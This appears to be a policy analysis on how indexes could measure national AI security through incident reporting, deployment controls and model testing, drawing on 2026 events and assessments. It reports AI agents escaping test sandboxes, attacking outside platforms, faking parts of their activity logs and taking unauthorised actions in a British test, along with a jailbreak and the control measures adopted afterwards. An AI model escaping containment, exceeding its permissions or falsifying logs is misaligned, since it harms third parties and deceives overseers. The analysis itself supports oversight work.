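The Californian law had its first big test in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from an internal test of their hacking skills. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to the broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

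A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law excludes safety tests only if they are designed to provoke deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion doesn't cover its test, although KQED reads the law as if it does. Outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds a lot like deceiving the developer. The state may have decided that this deception didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe enough to require a report.

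OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organisation. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did investigate the attack with OpenAI's permission. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

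One argument for a high threshold is that a small office that received a report of every failed test might miss the one that mattered. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists how to triage incident reports among the choices California still has to make, but it also says the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Requiring reports of serious harm and accepting voluntary reports of near misses would meet both concerns fairly well.

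California may lower its threshold for incident reporting. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended wider reporting, citing dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The recommendations are not yet law.

Companies face the same incentive as Countries A and B. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Meta later disclosed incidents of its own. KQED warns that silence from other developers doesn't mean they had no such incidents, yet a ranking that favors fewer disclosed incidents would put those developers first.

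### Nineteen actions in a British test

The clearest example of what a press-based count would miss comes from Britain. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of AI models' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in 10 of 122 test runs, AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Staff contained the problem within about an hour, and the institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

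No newspaper seems to have covered these events before the institute disclosed them. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported them in *Civil Service World* on 6 August. A database could then include the case, but only because the institute had looked for the problem and published what it found.

Even then, an editor would have to decide whether this was one incident, ten or 19, and whether to record it under Britain, which ran the test, or the United States, whose companies built the models. If an index penalises recorded incidents, recording the case under Britain would lower Britain's score, and a country that never tests models would overtake it.

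AISI also published the number of tests in which nothing went wrong, which press reports usually leave out. Its figures imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, since the testers had switched off some safety filters and allowed internet access, and mistakes in the set-up made some tasks seem impossible. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity. But another laboratory could repeat the test and compare its rate with these, which it couldn't do with a bare count of 19.

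The case shows lapses as well as good practice. The institute admits that it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models improved, and that it had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran.

### Which reporting measures could be a proxy?

Whether a country has a reporting duty is the easiest thing to check but the weakest evidence. California's duty was in force all summer but didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. Index makers who use this indicator should score what triggers a report, and give credit to duties that cover near misses and failures inside a company's own tests.

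Time to report is a better measure because it records an action, but the result depends on the starting point. Both of California's deadlines run from discovery, which the company is best placed to date. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models within days of Hugging Face's announcement, but more than six weeks after it first noticed irregular activity in May. AISI's disclosure came within nine days of its first alert. An index should measure from the first warning sign, and an auditor should be able to check that date.

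The share of incidents investigated is a closer measure of protection, but poor recording can inflate it. Suppose Country A has 100 incidents, records 80 and investigates 40, while Country B has 200, records 40 and investigates 30. B has investigated 75% of its recorded incidents and A 50%, but A has investigated 40% of all its incidents and B only 15%. Using the two-list estimate of total incidents would improve this measure, as would counting only investigations by people outside the company who can examine its safeguards.

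Published corrective action is probably the best of the four. It shows that somebody found a failure, worked out the cause and decided what to change. AISI announced tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that each task is solvable. An announced fix may not have been made, so an inspector should return a few months later to see whether it is in place. A regulator can publish the type of failure and remedy while leaving out details that would help attackers. A country with no developers can do this too, for example when its health regulator makes a hospital correct a faulty diagnostic tool. A country that records no incidents would get no score on this measure, although it would get full marks on a raw count.

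## Deployment controls: the 24-country assessment and the American interventions of 2026

The United States has no law requiring AI developers to get permission before releasing a model. But in June 2026 its government made Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using, and two weeks later it got OpenAI to hold back a new one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, published on the legal site Lawfare, treats the result as de facto licensing. By mid-October the administration had still not released the framework behind it, so outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

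Powers like these are deployment controls. They come closer to protection than most things that index makers count, because a government can use them to take a dangerous model away from people misusing it, which a research paper can't do. But the American case is awkward to score because the government acted forcefully with almost no public rules for doing so. A November 2026 assessment of 24 countries has detailed rules for grading deployment controls, and the American events are a hard test of those rules.

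### 130 yes-or-no facts

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses countries on 22 indicators in six groups. The indicators are based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The researchers record a document, publisher, date and web address for each answer. The assessment counts laws and institutions that existed on 31 August 2026, and actions such as penalties that took place between January 2024 and that date. It excludes military AI.

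The researchers give each country a tier on each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. Each tier has conditions based on particular facts, and the researchers start at S and work down until the country meets a tier's conditions. They don't add up points, so a country can't make up for a missing power by having many documents. They also don't combine the tiers into a total or ranking. Countries in tier S or A have what the conference calls "relatively stable arrangements".

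Yi Zeng, who led the *Global Index for AI Safety*, also co-led this assessment, but its method is very different. A rule counts only if it deals specifically with AI or mentions it, which excludes most of the cybercrime laws that earned points in the older index. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, whereas the older index ignored the AI Act.

The conference also states that "adoption of a rule is not equivalent to implementation". For facts about implementation, the researchers want a record of enforcement, an incident response or an exercise. This is a good principle, but it applies to the facts and not to the tiers, and a country can reach tier A on some indicators with documents alone. On independent verification, for example, a country qualifies if one law requires an outside assessment before certain systems go into use and another requires supervision afterwards, even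 if no assessment has ever taken place.

A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. The conference warns that an arrangement may exist anyway, because governments differ in how much they publish. A low tier may therefore reflect poor disclosure. The conference also chose the countries partly because they had enough public information, so the 24 are probably more open than the average country. It advises against applying the results to other countries.

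### The rules for deployment control

The deployment control indicator has six facts:

1. High-risk or frontier AI systems need approval, a licence or a filing before deployment.
2. The law or an official body requires measures to reduce risk.
3. Domestic companies or institutions publish descriptions of their permissions and access controls.
4. Arrangements exist for suspending or withdrawing a system, rolling it back to an earlier version or letting a human take over.
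5. An authority has actually started a suspension, withdrawal or restriction since 2024.
6. Domestic companies or institutions publish records of safety tests or risk reduction before deployment, for specific systems.

| Tier | Conditions |
|---|---|
| S | Facts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| A | Facts 1, 4 and 5, or facts 2, 4, 5 and 6 |
| B | Fact 1 or 2, plus at least one of 3, 5 and 6 |
| C | At least one of facts 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
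| D | Anything less |

Both routes to tier A require a standing arrangement for stopping a system (fact 4) and a case in which an authority stepped in (fact 5), so a country with excellent laws that it has never used gets a B at most. A country that meets none of facts 1 to 4 is in tier D, with countries that have done nothing, even if a minister has pulled a dangerous model off the market with no rule to rely on.

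Fact 5 is the weak point. As worded, it covers interventions of any size and for any reason, so a regulator could apparently satisfy it by suspending one obscure chatbot. A country where nothing has yet needed stopping also can't score above B, however well prepared it is.

The rules for safety research handle the problem of paper counts fairly well. Having domestic papers or technical reports is one of six facts assessed, and on its own it lifts a country no higher than tier C. It is recorded as yes or no, so a country with one paper gets the same credit as China with its thousands. Tier B requires a national research institution or programme, an official method for assessing risk, or a published report from a government or national institution. A country with dedicated research funding but no results stays in tier D. However, one official report is enough for tier B, and a government could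 produce one in a few months.

### Why standards do better than controls

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A | What tier A takes, apart from rules and memberships |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | About two thirds | Nothing |
| Risk monitoring | About two thirds | An official risk report |
| Laws, policies and ethics | More than half | An investigation, regulatory meeting or penalty over a specific AI product |
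| Safety research | Nearly half | A report from a government or national institution |
| Adversarial and system testing | Fewer than 40% | Published test results |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter | A record of handling a specific incident |
| Deployment control | About a fifth | A suspension, withdrawal or restriction |

A fifth of the 24 countries is probably five. The World Internet Conference concludes that countries have built institutions and rules but are weaker at the practical work of testing, verifying and responding.

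That's probably true, but the indicators also differ in difficulty. A country can reach tier A on standards by adopting international standards as its own, sitting on the international AI standards committee and publishing a plan. Countries do worst on five indicators: deployment control, incident reporting, registering and auditing AI systems, data and supply chains, and the division of legal responsibility. On all five, tier A also requires an authority to have acted since 2024, although formal guidance is enough for legal responsibility. So the gap between two thirds and one fifth doesn't only reflect how much effort countries put into each.

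Comparing laws with deployment control is fairer, because both require official action. More than half of the countries have at least looked into a specific AI product and have some binding or proposed AI rule. Far fewer have a standing power to stop a system and have actually stopped one. Regulators seem readier to investigate AI products than to stop them.

The 13 high-income countries are well ahead here too. The eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorest (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) have similar results overall. The conference adds that income doesn't fully explain the differences.

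### Does the assessment favour China?

The World Internet Conference (2026) describes itself as an international organisation, founded in July 2022 and based in Beijing. Zeng also co-chairs its AI committee, according to China Daily (2025). Another co-lead, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the University of Cambridge, but the writing group comes from Chinese universities, Zeng's Beijing institute and the conference itself. The listed contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, which sell AI under Chinese rules. They also include foreign bodies such as the British Standards Institution, but none of the leading American developers.

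The November assessment's format leaves little room to flatter China because it gives newspapers no rank to report, whereas the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai ranked China second in July. The choice of facts still helps China to some extent. A filing system satisfies fact 1 for deployment control. It also counts under the indicator on registering AI systems, where a country without any registration or filing scheme can't get above tier C. A country that regulates AI strictly but requires no approval or filing can't reach tier S for deployment control. The filing route to tier A also requires three facts, while the other route requires four.

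Open governments and countries whose companies publish a lot probably benefit from other indicators, such as audits of the government's own use of AI, official replies to public comments, and published tests of named models. On balance, the bias towards filing systems looks real but modest.

A more serious omission concerns the press. One indicator has "media oversight" in its title, but the researchers judge oversight mainly by whether the public has an official channel for complaints about AI. A government could imprison reporters for writing about a faulty system without lowering its score on that part of the indicator.

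### Eighteen days in June

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough, using a classified test of their hacking skills. The order does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

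| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on voluntary access |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which go offline for everyone |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to selected partners |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 8 July | Government reportedly clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
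| Early August | Officials reportedly finish the framework but don't publish it |

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

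Commerce gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. The company replied that the technique had found only minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it pointed out that the US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, which makes it harder to explain why officials objected only afterwards.

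The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added new filters for dangerous hacking requests. Although the government has no approval process, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as GovCon Wire reported.

OpenAI's case went differently. The company had shown officials its plans for GPT-5.6 in advance, and at their request it released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

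The government disputes the label. In July a White House official denied that the administration approves releases, but two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that it was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Critics on the right share Conner's view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto "involuntary" licensing regime and treats the two interventions as proof.

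### Four possible grades for the United States

Three of the six facts are easy to establish for the United States. American developers publish access controls (fact 3) and safety tests (fact 6), and the Commerce Department restricted two models (fact 5). The grade then depends on how generously a researcher interprets the other three.

| Reading | Facts met | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Only federal rules written for AI count | 3, 5, 6 | C |
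| California's safety law counts as a requirement to reduce risk | 2, 3, 5, 6 | B |
| The export power also counts as an arrangement for withdrawal | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | A |
| The unpublished framework also counts as an approval requirement | All six | S |

The same events can therefore support any tier except D. The second reading seems the fairest because the World Internet Conference accepts state rules, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The third reading is doubtful because general export law wasn't written for AI. The fourth is weaker still because the researchers need a public document and the framework it relies on is secret. The export licence requirement was public by mid-June but had ended by 31 August, so it counts as an action rather than a standing rule.

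So the United States gets a B, although it stopped two of the world's most capable models within hours. If it published its framework and the text turned out to be binding, its tier could rise even if officials did nothing differently.

### Was it capability or improvisation?

Very few governments could have done what Commerce did, because most have no authority over a developer like Anthropic. If the new filters work, the intervention also changed the product. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank very critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

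But containing a danger is only one part of national AI security capability, and the government did less well on the others. It didn't prevent the release, even though officials had taken part in testing, and it doesn't seem to have found the problem itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the decision to a jailbreak report that apparently came from Amazon, and criticizes the government for having no formal tests and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. According to PYMNTS, he told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, so there had been "no hiring of experts".

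The legal basis was also questionable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Although the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, it applied to foreigners from every country.

It's also unclear whether letting someone use a model is an export at all. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is released. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release.

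Commerce could reply that users can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, which is called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is converted into the object code that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can laboriously recover source code from object code, but the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country still exclude object code. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model count as a release.

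The export category for model weights might have been a firmer route, but the administration had abandoned it in May 2025. At least one company sued over the June letter. If a court had blocked the letter on the first day, the government might have had no other quick way to stop the models, which makes this kind of control a poor safeguard even if it works fast when nobody challenges it.

An improvised control is also hard to trust because nobody can check whether officials would treat two companies alike. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". Published thresholds would let outsiders spot favouritism, though they wouldn't rule it out.

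The June letter therefore shows little more than that the government had the power and the will to act. The GPT-5.6 episode is better evidence of a working control, because officials looked at the model before its release and lifted the limits 12 days after the launch. By August they had a written framework. The United States may well have had something like a system by the autumn, but the public can't tell how good it is.

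Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Conner wants Congress to write such a law, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and limits on how long a restriction lasts. Both proposals would slow the use of this power in some cases, and in an emergency there might not be time for a hearing. A temporary order that takes effect at once and expires unless officials justify it would deal with most of that problem.

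### China's filing system

China wrote its rules first. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that China has turned a registration process into licensing, and that the state can veto both the AI products citizens use and their output.

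By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system. The regulator names the services that pass, but it doesn't appear to publish how many it refuses, or how many it later removes and why.

The total is little help in judging how strict the check is without the number of refusals. If 310 services had applied, the regulator would have passed 97% of them and the filing might be close to a formality, whereas 1,000 applications would mean a pass rate of 30%. An outsider would also need to know why the others failed, because the regulator could refuse one chatbot for explaining how to make a nerve agent and another for discussing the Tiananmen Square protests.

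China clearly meets fact 1, and it meets fact 2 because providers must stop illegal output and correct the model. If its regulator has the power to suspend services and has used it on an AI product since 2024, China reaches tier A, which doesn't require published safety tests. On the fairest reading, the United States stays one tier lower despite its many published tests and two well-known interventions.

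That order is defensible if the indicator measures whether a country has a regular procedure. A Chinese developer knows before launch that it has to file, whereas OpenAI had to change its planned open launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. But a predictable procedure can check for the wrong things. Sam Daws of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in an article the World Internet Conference carried in April, sees a "high degree of similarity" between EU, American and Chinese legislation on testing and safe deployment. That seems to overstate the similarity in deployment controls, since Congress has passed no general law on releasing frontier models and China's filing rule is based on influence over public opinion.

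### When censorship or trade policy scores as safety

The Chinese rule shows a general problem with using deployment control as a proxy. The World Internet Conference asks whether an authority has stopped or restricted a system, but its published conditions don't mention what harm the authority wanted to prevent. A regulator that removes a chatbot for insulting the president gets the same "yes" as one that removes a chatbot for giving lethal medical advice.

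Trade policy can also be mistaken for safety policy. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026), an entry in a database of government measures, classifies the June letter as an export ban, under international trade. The letter fits that description because it restricted access by nationality. Its terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but not a French hospital. If the danger was a jailbreak that helps hackers, nationality is a bad guide to who will misuse it. The models went offline for Americans too, but only because Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality.

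A filing system deserves some credit whatever the state's motives, because a state that can find every chatbot on its market and shut one down the same day has staff, records and legal powers that would also work against a dangerous model. But motives still matter. The staff may spend their time on political speech and never learn to test for cyberattacks, and developers will put their effort into whatever the regulator checks.

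The power can also corrupt a safety process that began honestly. The James Madison Institute warns that a government that vets models before release can extract concessions from developers whose revenue depends on its approval. Conner gives the example of a secret list of trusted partners that includes the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee, giving one party the newest models before an election.

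An index could handle much of this by classifying the reason for each intervention as physical harm, crime, attacks on computer systems, privacy, political content or trade. It could then give credit for AI security only for the first three. Governments would be tempted to describe censorship as crime prevention, so the researchers should also ask for technical evidence that outsiders can check. The June letter and an unexplained Chinese removal would both fail this test.

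### Counting interventions

A count of interventions alone would be a worse measure than the tiers. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have 20 models up for release, and four of them are dangerous.

| | First regulator | Second regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Models stopped | 10 | 3 |
| Dangerous models stopped | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Harmless models stopped | 7 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The first regulator makes more than three times as many interventions but gives no more protection, and it deprives people of seven useful products. A good measure would need to count both the dangerous models a regulator missed and the harmless ones it stopped. Nobody knows these numbers at the time, although later tests and incidents can supply some of the information.

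Speed is easier to record. Anthropic disabled its models on the day the letter arrived, but response time should be measured from when officials first receive a warning, as with incident reports. The time to a justified decision matters too, because the government can act quickly and be wrong. This restriction lasted 18 days.

Even a fast control works only on models that run on a company's own servers, because a letter to a developer cannot remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A country that hosts mostly open-weight developers could therefore have an excellent suspension power but few models it could suspend.

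Index makers could also give credit for rehearsals. A regulator could pick a model, ask its developer to take a test copy offline, time the shutdown and publish what went wrong. A country with no recent emergency could then show that its powers work, and it would not need to suspend a harmless chatbot to improve its score. The World Internet Conference already counts emergency exercises with AI scenarios under another indicator, so it could fairly easily extend the idea to deployment control.

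## Testing the models a country builds or uses

A government that can withdraw a dangerous model still has to find out which models are dangerous, and the most direct way is to test them. Testers send a model harmful requests, or give it tools it could misuse, and record how often its safeguards work. The results are better evidence of protection than a law or a paper. But each score describes one model, and it is hard to turn scores for models into a score for a country.

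### Grades for nine companies

The best-known ratings of this kind grade companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Up to 3 June 2026, the institute's staff collected evidence for 37 indicators from company documents, news reports, results on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and a 35-question survey of the companies.

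Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to points on the usual American scale, averaged them for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Home country | Overall grade | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | B− | Yes |
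| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Britain (American owner) | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | C− | No |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D− | No |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey also ranked in the top five. This may be because careful companies are more open, or because the reviewers couldn't credit work they never heard about. The institute admits it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

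Test results make up very little of the index. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are safety benchmark scores, which with equal weights would account for about 7% of the overall grade (4/9 × 1/6). Most of the rest of the index concerns policies, documents and research. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score higher than Meta on current harms, but Meta is well ahead of both overall.

Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views. A company gets credit for answering the survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company with good safeguards could reasonably decline to do either. Companies also rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights, so the index can't assess this and covers safety much better than security.

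The index is more useful for tracking one company over time because 35 of the 37 indicators carry over from the previous edition. The 2026 edition records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger limits. A count of published safety policies would not have shown this, because several of these companies were publishing fuller policies at the same time.

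### When a company's grade becomes a country's score

The *Global Index for AI Safety* used the Future of Life Institute's company grades, so countries without a graded company apparently got nothing for that part. Only the first edition of the grades existed when the index came out. According to a forum post titled *Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, that edition graded six companies, and the only Chinese one was Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, so China's result for that part depended on one company.

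The 2026 edition helps by grading three Chinese companies, but an index maker would still have to decide how to combine their grades. The table applies three simple rules to the 2026 grades.

| Rule | United States | Britain | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best company | 2.66 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Average company | 1.73 | 2.01 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Worst company | 0.65 | 2.01 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

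The United States leads if the best company counts, and Britain leads under the other two rules because it has only one company to score. If the index maker assigned Google DeepMind to its owner's country, the United States, Britain would drop from first place to having no score. The worst company probably matters most for misuse, since a criminal can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, though the criminal can also choose a foreign model.

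France shows the problem most clearly. Mistral came last, with an F, although the European Union leads in regulation. These results are compatible because the F describes a French developer, while the EU's AI Act also covers the American models that French people use. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless calls the contrast "European dissonance".

Company grades can also reflect a country's laws. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they could judge Chinese companies fairly, and it says that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect that regulation. An index that added those grades to a separate score for laws would count the same rules twice. Yi Zeng, who led the *Global Index for AI Safety*, is now also one of the seven reviewers, so a second edition of his index could use his own grades as outside evidence.

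### American tests of Chinese models

Governments also test models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, has published several comparisons of Chinese and American models. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The official summary, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, says that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, adoption and security, the only one of the four that concerns protection.

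CAISI (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. The test covered nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Combined score | Hacking benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 71% |
| Anthropic Opus 4.6 | 999 | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 32% |
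| OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 32% |

The combined score comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that each 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek's model by 460 points, so its odds of solving the same task are about 12 times as high.

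The nine benchmarks measure what a model can do, including what it could do for an attacker, so a higher score may mean more danger. None of them tests a safeguard. A safety score that included the "eight months behind" figure would therefore measure the strength of China's AI industry rather than safety.

A joint test three months later did look at safeguards. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed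 the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. This is worrying, but the test can't be used to compare its safeguards with those of the American models, because the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The institutes call the results preliminary and note that Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run.

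### A rival state as the judge

The obvious criticism of these evaluations is that one competitor is evaluating the other. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, described the 2025 study as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", MeriTalk reported. An evaluator with that view might choose tests that favor its own side.

Chinese commentators have raised this objection about American assessments more broadly. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) translates a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major model release. In their introduction, the Chinese editors call the report a product of "confrontational" thinking and say that such security threats are invoked to lobby for action against China. *China works on AI safety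 benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that China is also building a state-led safety benchmark, which will cover problems such as data leaks and false answers. Each country could soon have a test on which its own models do best.

CAISI can defend its method reasonably well. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran DeepSeek's model with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. It also reported results that favour DeepSeek. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

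The weakness is that someone still has to choose which benchmarks to include. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, and much of the disagreement comes from tests that DeepSeek didn't report. Two of those tests are not public, which keeps developers from training a model on the questions but also keeps DeepSeek and everyone else from checking them. Britain's participation in the Kimi K3 test helps a little, though Britain is a close American ally. The results would be more convincing if a laboratory in a neutral country reran the same tests.

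A general problem with AI models is also easily mistaken for a national one. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August about Kimi K3's escape from a test environment. Khanna (2026) treats the escape as a reason to watch Chinese models more closely, but OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face a month earlier.

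### What the joint tests found

International testing avoids some of these problems because several governments work on the same models. The international network of AI institutes has published three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In the second and third, the institutes mainly wanted to develop better common testing methods and treated the scores as secondary.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which nine institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's restrictions. On average, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally within 10 to 15% of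 the English ones.

The institutes also had another AI model judge the answers, which is much cheaper than using people. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These disagreements are about as large as the gaps between languages, so an index that relied on the automated judge might rank countries by the judge's mistakes.

Translation caused subtler problems. The Canadian team reviewed the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there.

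The third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other passed 23%. Not all the failures were dangerous, because a model also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because of execution problems.

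The results for Farsi show how a model can seem safer in a language because it is less capable in it. One model scored eight points higher in Farsi than in English on protecting sensitive information. Its tools also failed more often in Farsi, so the Canadian reviewers suspected that it was worse at following an attacker's instructions in that language. The reviewers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

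Small samples add to the uncertainty. The stronger model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, with 156 tasks in each language. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.571 × 0.429 ÷ 156 + 0.474 × 0.526 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.11

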